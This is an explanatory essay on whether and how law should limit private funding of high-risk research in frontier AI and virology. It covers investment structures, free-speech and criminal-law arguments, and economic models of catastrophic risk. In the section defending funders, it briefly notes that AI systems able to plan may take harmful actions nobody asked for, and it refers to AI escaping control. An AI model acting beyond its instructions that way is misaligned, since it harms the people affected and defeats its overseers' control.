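# Regulating private investment in high-risk frontier technologies

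## How private money reaches dangerous research

Private individuals, companies and investment funds pay for most of the work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They also pay for much of the research in the life sciences, a small part of which could help someone make a biological weapon. Most countries have laws on handling dangerous germs and selling unsafe products, but few have much law on who may fund such research or on what terms. Some people think this is right, since paying a researcher is an ordinary lawful act. Others want limits on the funding, and still others want the law to control the research but not the funding.

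Both fields are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A virologist who finds the mutations that let a bird flu virus spread between mammals can tell vaccine makers what to prepare for, but the same list of mutations would help someone who wanted to start an epidemic. The payment for the work may be identical whether its purpose is peaceful or harmful.

### What each kind of money buys

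A funder is anyone who pays for research without doing it: an employer, a donor, a shareholder, a lender or a customer who pays in advance. Funders vary widely in how much say they have over what the researchers do. Many of the best-documented examples come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it went public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts and many of its contracts. Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

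Private funders have the most control over research when they employ the scientists. An employer chooses the question, supplies the equipment, usually owns the results and can dismiss a scientist who refuses to continue. Some employers also give scientists shares, and so a stake in the firm's success. Anthropic has created a class of voting stock for its staff. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a rival.

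Donors get no share in the results, and any control they have comes from the terms of the gift. A foundation can restrict a grant to one project, pay it in instalments and decline to renew it. Once the money has been given, American law generally makes a state's attorney general, not the donor, responsible for ensuring that a charity keeps to its purposes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donations.

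Venture investors buy shares in a company before it sells them to the public. They deal directly with the founders, so they can bargain for board seats, regular financial accounts or a veto over a sale of the company. Their terms depend on how badly the company needs them. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, yet Rijo found a ceiling of 12% on its stake.

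Buyers of public shares can usually sell whenever they like and get one vote per share, but at Anthropic those votes carry little influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven founders hold, through a company of their own, a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects the majority of the board. Business partners such as Google and Nvidia hold mostly non-voting shares. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the arrangement as a way to insulate the company from investor pressure. It prevents shareholders from forcing the company either to grow faster or to stop.

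Those shareholders also have limited liability, which means they can lose no more than they invested. Someone who bought one Anthropic share at the offering price of $83 can lose at most $83, even if a court orders the company to pay billions in damages.

Lenders get interest and a repayment date but no vote, though their contracts can narrowly restrict what the money is for. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% while a breach of the agreement lasts, that they cover only the quarterly rent on chips an Anthropic subsidiary leases from Broadcom, and that Anthropic can never draw them as cash. Amazon and Google also lend through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can swap for shares, and both have promised Anthropic more money on conditions. The known conditions concern revenue and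 computing capacity, so they reward growth. Hindustan Times, relaying Bloomberg, puts Google's conditional promise at $20 billion, while Rijo puts it at $30 billion.

Some of the borrowing does not appear as debt on the developer's balance sheet. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backstops the debt. The first such deal, named Big Sky, raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another of $63 billion in October. A law that covered only investments in AI developers would miss these lenders, because they lend to a company that owns chips and does no research.

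Developers also buy computing capacity years ahead. They promise a cloud company a minimum payment, and the cloud company can rely on that promise to build data centres. Anthropic has promised at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's total long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* traces a lower total of $518 billion to an earlier draft of the prospectus, and another of $807 billion to a MarketWatch estimate that mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

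A cloud contract with minimum payments gives the cloud company no formal say over research, but it makes a pause more expensive, since a developer that stopped training would still owe those payments. It also makes it harder to tell who is funding whom. Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays them for computing, an arrangement critics call circular.

Last, a firm can pay for research out of its own earnings. It then needs no outsider's agreement, and management decides within any limits the board sets. The largest technology companies have mostly worked this way, though they are reaching the end of what their earnings allow. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta put $496.7 billion into data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the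 Turkish site Hisse.net. Their operations brought in $498 billion over the same months. A year earlier, the gap between the two figures was $144.3 billion. The companies have therefore turned to lenders. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that they and the software firm Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months.

OpenAI is further from covering its costs. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares.

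### How much money there is

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Most of it came from Amazon, which committed $50 billion, and from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). About $3 billion came from individuals who invested through their banks. In November OpenAI raised more, at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC's unnamed sources, puts the sum at $15 billion, about half of what the company had first hoped for. The November figures are less certain than the March ones, because The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from OpenAI about the round when the first $11 billion came in.

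Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Its share offering and a private sale of non-voting shares to seven chip and cloud companies came to about $119.5 billion before fees, Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. At the offering price it was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including staff options and similar claims on its shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Smaller developers raise sums that would have been the largest in the field a few years ago. Nairametrics reports a $20 billion round for Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, and a round of about $12 billion that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was close to completing in October.

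Capital spending, which buys long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, is larger still. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the spending plans that four companies gave investors in October, and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports SpaceX's plan, citing the Financial Times.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
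| Amazon | $220 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Fitzgerald |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | $88.1 billion | Finance.ua |

These figures overstate how much money goes into frontier research, because the same data centres also run search engines, social networks and other companies' software, and Amazon's total includes its warehouses.

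The available estimates for the life sciences are older. Research!America, a group that campaigns for health research, estimated that American industry spent roughly $160 billion on medical and health research in 2020, about two-thirds of the national total. Nearly all of that pays for work that could not cause an epidemic, and nobody publishes a reliable figure for the rest.

The national totals for the two fields are of a similar order, but AI costs far more to enter. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and another $5 billion in the third quarter. That spending covers running models for customers as well as training them, so no single model cost that much, but a newcomer would still need billions to compete. By contrast, David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of the smallpox virus,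 from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, as Kai Kupferschmidt reported in *Science* in 2017. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to make a safer smallpox vaccine, funded the work.

Evans's $100,000 project relied on a working university laboratory and his years of experience with pox viruses, so a beginner would need more money. Even so, the amount Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter could have funded 50,000 such projects. Only a few dozen companies and funds can finance a frontier AI model, and their deals tend to appear in the press or in securities filings. Many more people could raise $100,000, and their spending would attract little notice.

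### Whose risk

Investors call a venture high-risk when they stand a good chance of losing their money. In the debate over dangerous research, the term refers to a low probability of very large harm to third parties. A laboratory that earns steady fees for altering viruses may be a safe investment despite the danger it poses to the public, while a company developing a new heart drug may be a terrible investment but pose no such danger.

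Even a very small chance of an accident can matter if the accident would be large enough. If a hypothetical laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. In almost every year the actual toll is zero, the accounts look healthy and the investors have no reason to complain. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction. The textbook example is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Much of the case for limiting private funding starts from externalities.

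Anthropic warned its investors of both kinds of risk. Its growth is likely to slow, perhaps sharply, which would cost its shareholders money. AI could also lead to new biological weapons, which would harm people with no stake in the company. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* highlights this second warning. Not everyone accepts that the probability of disaster is low. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%. If he is right, AI is a worse case than the definition requires, because the harm would be vast and its probability would not be low.

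### Four points at which the law can act

Suppose a rich man sends $100,000 to a small laboratory and asks it to make a flu virus spread more easily. A legislature that wanted to prevent this could regulate the source of the money by barring certain payers, such as foreign governments or people under sanctions. It could regulate the transaction by making the bank report the transfer or hold it until an official agrees. It could regulate the research by forbidding the experiment, whoever pays. Or it could regulate the product or its use by banning the sale of the altered virus, punishing anyone who releases it, and making the laboratory compensate the victims.

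The law already regulates public share sales at the point of transaction. Anthropic could not complete its offering until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, had declared its registration statement effective. But the SEC is concerned with whether buyers have the facts they need. The article in Common Dreams concedes that the SEC can delay an offering but cannot block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous, a limit its author wants Congress to change.

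Governments usually regulate the research stage through licences, which a person must obtain from a public authority before starting an activity and can later lose. When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it let them build and run reactors only under federal licence. Proposals for AI often regulate this stage too. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to cap the computing used to train and run AI systems and to require proof of safety before anyone develops the most capable ones. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even if they took care. The caps and safety proofs apply to the work and the running system, and the liability applies to the resulting harm, regardless of who funded the work.

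Regulators can control the funding, the research or the product, and their choice affects which firms they can reach. Controls on funding would reach firms that pay for research from their own earnings, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, only when they borrow or issue shares. Controls on research would reach them at any time, provided that inspectors can find the work. A data centre that draws as much power as a city is much easier to find than a two-room biology laboratory. Controls on the product come last and can come too late, because a virus can escape from a laboratory that never planned to sell anything.

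## The view that paying researchers is ordinary lawful activity

Companies routinely pay scientists without asking permission, and on one view they should be free to do so even when the research is dangerous, because paying someone to do lawful work is itself lawful. Few writers defend the funders directly. Those who come closest mostly defend AI developers or scientists against regulation, but funders can use the same arguments, since it is hard to condemn a payment for research that nobody has forbidden.

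### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the general rule, stated in the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, that nobody may prevent what the law does not forbid. In criminal law, the US Constitution has a related rule that neither Congress nor a state may punish an act that was legal when the person did it. A funder therefore needs no special permission, and anyone who objects has to point to a law that forbids the funding.

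Second, the deal between funder and researcher is an ordinary contract. A virologist who joins a drug company has agreed to the salary and can resign. An investor who buys shares in an AI developer accepts that they may lose the money. Courts routinely enforce such contracts, unless the contracts break a law or violate a settled public policy.

Third, research produces knowledge, which harms nobody until someone acts on it. By 2011, American and Dutch teams had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread easily among ferrets, which catch the same flu viruses as people. The US government's biosecurity advisers asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave some details out of the teams' papers because they feared someone would repeat the work. *Science as Speech* (Ram 2017) recounts that the advisers changed their minds after a 60-day moratorium and an international summit, partly because knowing the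 mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Both journals published the papers in full. A reader who wanted to start an epidemic would still have had to make the virus and release it.

These steps imply that the payment itself wrongs nobody. The researcher agreed to it, and the victims of any later attack have a complaint against the attacker, not against a company that paid a salary years before.

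The third step is the weakest, because some research can do harm without anyone making a later decision. A virus can escape from a laboratory through a torn glove, and an AI system may take harmful steps that nobody asked for. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, explains that systems able to plan and carry out a series of actions are getting closer to being independent actors, which makes it harder to find a person to blame.

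Scientists have sometimes treated knowledge as dangerous. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, ruled out graphite and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Publishing the graphite result might have changed their programme.

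A defender of this view can answer that a leak is a reason for safer laboratories, and that Szilard and his colleagues withheld their results voluntarily. Both answers are fair, but the first implies that the law may need to control the research, and the second depends on scientists being as cautious as Szilard.

### Whether research counts as speech

Some defenders go further and argue that American legislatures could not ban much of this research, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. James Weinstein (2009) points out in *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* that the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether there is a right to do research.

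The right to publish the results is much less in doubt. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a scheme for classifying AI research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Experiments are a harder case. In 1978 the law professor John Robertson argued that if the Constitution protects scientific publication, it must also protect the work that makes publication possible, much as a free press needs some freedom to gather news. Ram shares his aim but rejects this argument. The Supreme Court has never settled how far a right to gather news extends, and the argument has no obvious limit, since someone could claim constitutional protection for baking a cake in order to write about it. She also doesn't accept that an experiment is itself a message, because a scientist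 working alone with cells in a dish isn't communicating with anyone.

Ram would instead ask why the government is acting. She adapts a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under her version, a restriction on research would have to fall within the government's powers and serve an important interest unrelated to stopping people from learning something. It would also have to go no further than that interest requires.

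Under this test, a rule that confines dangerous flu research to high-containment laboratories would probably survive, because it guards against leaks. A ban based on fear of how others might use the results would probably fail, because its purpose would be to keep the knowledge from existing. Ram argues that such a ban might also achieve little if laboratories abroad could do the same work. She makes an exception for knowledge so dangerous that a court would let the government block its publication, and she thinks knowledge with no peaceful use might also be treated differently. She doubts that much research on infectious disease lacks a peaceful use.

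McDonald (2005), in *Government Regulation or Other "Abridgements" of Scientific Research*, sees less protection. He concludes that the First Amendment protects scientific communication, and that courts may review research rules that interfere with it, but that there is no First Amendment right to do research as such. On his reasoning, scientists in private industry have a weaker claim than academics because they do not ordinarily publish. That is a serious problem for private funders, who often pay for results they intend to keep secret.

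Keane, in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, also argues for narrower First Amendment protection for research. He discusses California, where voters created a state constitutional right to do stem cell research in 2004 and the state backed it with $3 billion over ten years. Weinstein would have courts intervene only when a restriction actually affects an individual right, and leave questions of general welfare to elected legislatures. Robert Post, in *Constitutional restraints on the regulations of scientific speech and scientific research* (2009), rejects any single answer for all research and would examine how each act relates to constitutional values.

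A newer group of writers applies free-speech law to AI. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on two lines of Supreme Court cases. One gives Americans a right to receive ideas from any source. The other protects editorial choices, which Barthold says include a developer's choice of training data, goals and guardrails. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, compares AI to the printing press and argues that the law should not separate the tools that produce knowledge from the knowledge itself. Musk's xAI has made a similar argument in court. According to R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, xAI sued Colorado, arguing that a state law pushed developers to change their systems to fit the state's moral views.

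*LLMs and SCOTUS*, a post on the blog Bet On It, takes the argument furthest, claiming that once AI output counts as speech, almost all regulation of AI is illegal. One reader replied convincingly that even if the output is speech, most proposed rules apply to conduct, such as safety testing or the handling of data.

Courts have disagreed about whether even ordinary software is speech. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that treated his encryption program as a weapon and required a licence to export it. A federal court in California sided with him. Mark and Scher report that the appeals judges declined to treat object code, the machine-readable version of a program, as speech. Ram cites a 2001 decision in which another appeals court did. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind an AI model but not its weights, the numbers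 it learns in training. They also expect a licensing system for AI models to survive a challenge more easily than a system for keeping research secret.

Where research does count as speech, its funders gain protection too. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on federal employees taking fees for speeches and articles, even though they could still speak and write without pay. By the same reasoning, a legislature that could not forbid an experiment would struggle to forbid paying for it. But a funder's claim is only as strong as the researcher's, so if the Constitution does not protect making a more contagious virus, it does not protect funding that work either.

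### Freedom to invest and to innovate

European Union law gives investors more direct protection. The EU's founding treaties forbid restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and between them and other countries, with exceptions on grounds such as public security. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a freedom to conduct a business and states that scientific research shall be free of constraint.

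These freedoms have limits. In a 2013 case about television rights, the EU's Court of Justice held that governments may restrict the freedom to conduct a business in many ways in the public interest. But in 2000, in a case brought by the Church of Scientology, it had ruled against a French law requiring prior approval for foreign investments that might threaten public policy or security. The court objected that investors could not tell from the law which investments needed approval. A European country that wanted to limit the funding of dangerous research would therefore need to define the research precisely and show a serious threat.

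Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) makes one of the best-known American arguments against requiring permission in advance. Thierer argues that people should by default be free to try out new technologies, and that society should deal with most problems after they appear. He says that regulators who must approve an invention first tend to imagine the worst case, and that policy based on worst cases prevents the best outcomes. He adds that people learn to manage a technology by using it, which they cannot do if nobody is allowed to build it.

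Thierer would still allow precaution where someone can show that a technology threatens serious harm, especially if the harm would be immediate and irreversible. Critics of AGI and dangerous virology believe both pose such threats. They can accept his default and still reject his conclusion for these fields, so the disagreement is over how likely a catastrophe is and how much proof to require before acting.

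The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, sets a high burden of proof for restricting AI. In September 2026 it criticized the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Superintelligence generally means an AI system far more capable than people in most domains. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He called the benefits of AI tangible and many of the worst risks speculative, and he wanted safety research to continue alongside development. He warned that China would not stop.

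The benefits of research are a good reason to be careful about a ban, and they may go well beyond what investors earn, since much of their value reaches people who never paid for the research. But Castro's comparison is uneven. He describes the bill as a ban on future advances, so the benefits it would sacrifice are predictions, just as the risks are. His statement gives no estimate of the size of either. Someone who expected enormous benefits could still favour a delay if the chance of disaster were high enough.

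### Whether building AGI is already a crime

The case for the funders assumes that the research is legal, which some people who fear AGI have questioned. Suppose a company knows that the system it is building could kill everyone, but it doesn't want to hurt anyone and tells nobody outside the company. Federal terrorism law would fit this case poorly, because it defines domestic terrorism as covering only acts that break a criminal law and appear intended, for example, to intimidate the public or coerce a government.

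Reckless endangerment is a closer match. It is mainly a state offence, with no general federal version. The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws from 1962 that many states have drawn on, applies it to anyone who recklessly does something that puts or may put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Acting recklessly means knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignoring it, in a way that falls far below how a law-abiding person would behave. The offence is a misdemeanour under the code. New York also has a felony version, which requires a grave risk of death and a depraved indifference to human life.

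*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers "yes and no" to the question of whether building such a system is already illegal. The post, written by a non-lawyer, compares AI developers to a builder who uses poor materials in a bridge, or to someone who fails to control a dangerous animal they own. However, American courts prefer to punish dangers similar to those that have already killed people. No AI system has caused human extinction, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the danger was close enough to a familiar one.

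A prosecutor might find it fairly easy to prove that a developer knew of the risk, since statements such as Amodei's 25% estimate could be evidence. Proving that the risk was substantial would be harder, because experts disagree so widely. A developer would also argue that the possible benefits to medicine and science justified the risk, and that its competitors were openly doing the same thing. Some states also require an actual danger, and a Pennsylvania court held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone was not enough. A developer could argue that an unfinished model, like an unloaded gun, poses no actual danger.

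Past prosecutions suggest how much a court would want to see. Just Security describes three:

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto, Indiana | Three people died when a car's fuel tank caught fire, and prosecutors said that Ford knew of the flaw | The jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide |
| Self-driving car, Tempe, Arizona | A test car killed a pedestrian | Prosecutors charged the backup driver but neither the company nor its engineers |
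| Marjorie Knoller, California | Her dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings | The jury convicted her of second-degree murder and other crimes |

Each case began with a death. Knoller, the only one of these defendants whom a jury convicted, had repeatedly seen the same two dogs threaten people. A warning that some future AI system might escape control is much less specific than what she had seen. The LessWrong author notes that Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI because a gunman used ChatGPT to help plan a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. But that investigation also followed deaths, so it would not show that a prosecutor can act before a disaster.

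The author also suggests prosecuting in another country and mentions Canada, where prosecutors are said to use public endangerment charges most often. Canada's offence of common nuisance covers people who endanger the lives of the public. But it requires an unlawful act or the breach of a legal duty, so a prosecutor would still have to find a rule the developer had broken.

Funders face even less legal risk, because American prosecutors must generally prove that a person meant to help a crime succeed to convict them of aiding it. Just Security cites the website Backpage, whose staff edited prostitution advertisements to hide their purpose and coached customers on getting past the site's own moderators. Several executives went to prison or pleaded guilty.

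FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, but it treated them like its other customers, and prosecutors dropped their case against it four days into the trial. An investor who buys shares in a laboratory looks more like FedEx, while a funder who designed an illegal experiment and helped to hide it would look more like Backpage. In either case there must be a crime to assist, and American law seldom makes the research a crime, except under statutes on weapons.

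### Whether it should stay lawful

Some of the fiercest critics of AGI research agree that it is legal. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls the work "totally legal" and argues that even publishing clever new AI algorithms should be illegal. The research's legality does not answer these critics, because they want to change the law. The French declaration of 1789 could allow such a change, since the article that protects whatever the law does not forbid also lets the law forbid actions that harm society.

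Legislatures have made such changes before. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, at least six American states banned all human cloning, even for research, while California chose to fund cloning research with public money, as Ram recounts. Supporters of private funding have to defend it against a new law by appealing to the value of free inquiry, the benefits of research and the harm of mistaken bans, because its current legality does not show that it should stay legal.

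Defenders of this view also have to explain why paying a salary is neutral when the funder chose the goal. A man who hires an arsonist is not excused because someone else set the fire. A drug company that funds a vaccine project doesn't intend to hurt anyone, but it may still have chosen a dangerous way to reach a good end, as Tonix arguably did with horsepox. A researcher may carry out such a project only because someone offered to pay for it.

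Defenders of this view have a good argument when the funder has little control over the research. Someone who owns one Anthropic share did not choose what the company trains and could not stop it. The argument is much weaker for an employer that directs the work. If responsibility depends on control, a rule that treated every funder alike would be too harsh on small shareholders or too lenient on employers.

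A similar difficulty is that the people who might catch an escaped virus never agreed to the contract between the funder and the researcher. A defender can reply that car makers and chemical plants also put strangers at risk without asking them, and that society usually deals with this through safety rules and compensation. That works when the harm is small enough to compensate, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic that killed millions.

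Many kinds of lawful work need official permission, but the people who fund the work do not need permission themselves. In February 2016 Britain's regulator for embryo research let scientists edit the genes of human embryos for research, though not for use in patients. The scientists needed the licence regardless of who funded them. American researchers who study human subjects often have to submit their plans to a review board, which can refuse permission, but their funders do not have to apply. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger has attacked this review system as a form of censorship.

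These examples support the defenders' view by showing that a government can control risky work without licensing the people who pay for it. But such payments seem ordinary because the work is already regulated. A patient can pay a surgeon without investigating the surgeon's training, because a medical board has already checked it. Investors in an American AI developer have no such assurance, because the company needs no federal licence to train a model.

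## The case for limiting private funding

A scientist usually can't pursue a dangerous idea until someone pays for staff, equipment and materials, so the funder often decides whether the work happens. People who want to limit private funding argue that private funders are badly placed to make that decision, even when they are honest and well informed. A funder may keep much of the gain from a risky project while strangers, whom nobody has consulted, bear most of the harm. One mistaken funder can start a project that all the others have turned down, and the funders of rival teams can push each other into taking more risk.

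### What the funder can lose

In a hypothetical example, an investment fund puts $2 billion into a project that has a 99% chance of earning it $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $5 trillion. Limited liability caps the fund's loss at the $2 billion it invested. Its expected gain is therefore 99% of $10 billion minus 1% of $2 billion, or about $9.9 billion.

The calculation for society must include the whole disaster, and a 1% chance of losing $5,000 billion is an expected loss of $50 billion. It must also include benefits to other people, such as patients who avoid an illness. If success would bring those people $30 billion, the project's expected net loss to society is about $10 billion, but if it would bring them $60 billion, the expected net gain is about $19 billion.

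The fund would go ahead in both cases because it doesn't count benefits to other people. Whether it should go ahead depends on quantities that nobody knows well. Even with only $30 billion of outside benefits, the project would be worth doing if the chance of disaster were 0.7% instead of 1%, and nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented disaster that precisely.

The fund has little reason to try, since it would expect to profit as long as the chance of disaster was below 83%. A funder who would die in the disaster has more at stake, but his death is still a tiny part of the total harm. If he valued his survival at $100 billion, he would stop only when the chance of disaster reached about 9%.

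In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio compares AI developers to fossil fuel companies and to the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. He adds that when a risk is very uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will solve the problem in time.

But benefits can be externalities too, and for most inventions they are huge. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations over the previous half-century. If the fund's $10 billion were 2.2% of the project's total value, other people would receive about $445 billion, and the expected gain to society would be about $400 billion, even after accounting for the chance of disaster. On these figures, private investors already fund too little research, and a limit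 would reduce that funding further.

Supporters of limits can reply that Nordhaus's figure is an average over ordinary innovations, almost none of which could have killed millions of people. A government can address a general shortage of research with subsidies while restricting the small part that is dangerous. This reply works well for the life sciences but less well for AGI, because the system that might cause a catastrophe is also the one that might cure diseases. Aguirre thinks society can separate the benefits from the danger by building powerful AI tools that lack either the autonomy or the generality of AGI, but nobody knows how much of the benefit such tools could deliver.

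### How much danger growth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models the trade-off between economic growth and the risk of human extinction. In the model, an AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year it runs. Society chooses how long to run it, and if people survive, they keep the higher consumption permanently.

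In this model, society should run the AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about six for Americans, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With 10% annual growth, the ratio is 10 at a yearly risk of 1%, so society should start, but only 5 at a risk of 2%, so society should never start. The cutoff is a risk of about 1.7%.

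A society that starts should also stop at some point, because richer people have more to lose by dying. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a number called the coefficient of risk aversion. For a yearly risk of 1%, Jones finds:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
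|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% risks to illustrate the trade-off. He also describes an exception to the cautious results in the lower rows. If AI helped people live much longer, even a cautious society might accept a large risk of extinction, because the lives saved would offset the lives at risk. Bengio would rather find a cure for cancer a little later and use the time to learn how to control AI. His answer is reasonable if the delay is short and the safety research succeeds, but some patients would die before the cure arrived.

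Private funders have less reason than society to spend on safety, because they have no financial reason to count every life at risk. A developer that spends on safety mostly protects people who pay it nothing. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that the usual American valuation of life implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of its scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income every year to reduce the risk from AI, even if the lives of future generations are given no value. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and Jones believes the right amount is far above current spending.

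Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. People may later discover that the new technology does great harm, and some sectors using it will then be unable to switch back to the old one. Each year without such a discovery makes a disaster less likely. Society should therefore begin with the sectors where the technology could do the least damage and extend it to others as confidence grows.

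The paper's numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful in this way. The damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not stop using it. Twenty years without such damage would reduce the estimated chance to about 8%. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption is slower in the second case because a more powerful technology would do more damage.

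In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because each considers only the damage that falls on itself. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. One remedy they propose is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

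Acemoglu and Lensman's model covers the use of a technology, so it leaves out accidents in the laboratory that developed it. It also assumes that firms keep all the value they produce. If firms kept only a few per cent, as Nordhaus found for innovators, they might adopt the technology too slowly instead. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions and accept that faster adoption could be best if regulators could prevent misuse. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many cases, making firms pay after they cause harm works better than restricting them beforehand. This approach is less helpful when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

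All these results depend on estimates of catastrophic risk, about which experts disagree widely. A critic can fairly object that governments should not restrict research on the basis of invented numbers. Bengio would put the burden of proof on those who oppose restrictions, since he thinks extinction is so bad that society should make sure its probability is infinitesimal. Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives his view some support, because in it any chance of large damage lengthens the optimal delay, even when the expected damage is small.

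A limit on private funding needs some evidence of danger, because Bengio's standard, taken literally, would let anyone who could imagine a disaster stop almost any project. But disagreement about the risk is a poor reason to leave the decision to a funder who would go ahead at almost any estimate of it.

### When one optimist is enough

Even funders who care only about the public good can end up paying for too much dangerous research. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when any one of several independent actors can start a project, it goes ahead if the most optimistic of them overestimates its value, even if the others judge it correctly.

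Suppose each of *N* funders has a probability *p* of wrongly backing a harmful project. If they judge independently, the probability that at least one backs it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 20 funders and a 5% chance of error each, that probability is 64%. The problem is worse where entry is cheap, as it is in parts of biology, because more funders can take part. With a thousand funders, even a 1-in-1,000 chance of error each gives a 63% chance that at least one backs the project.

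Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who had one or two dozen rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so before him. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

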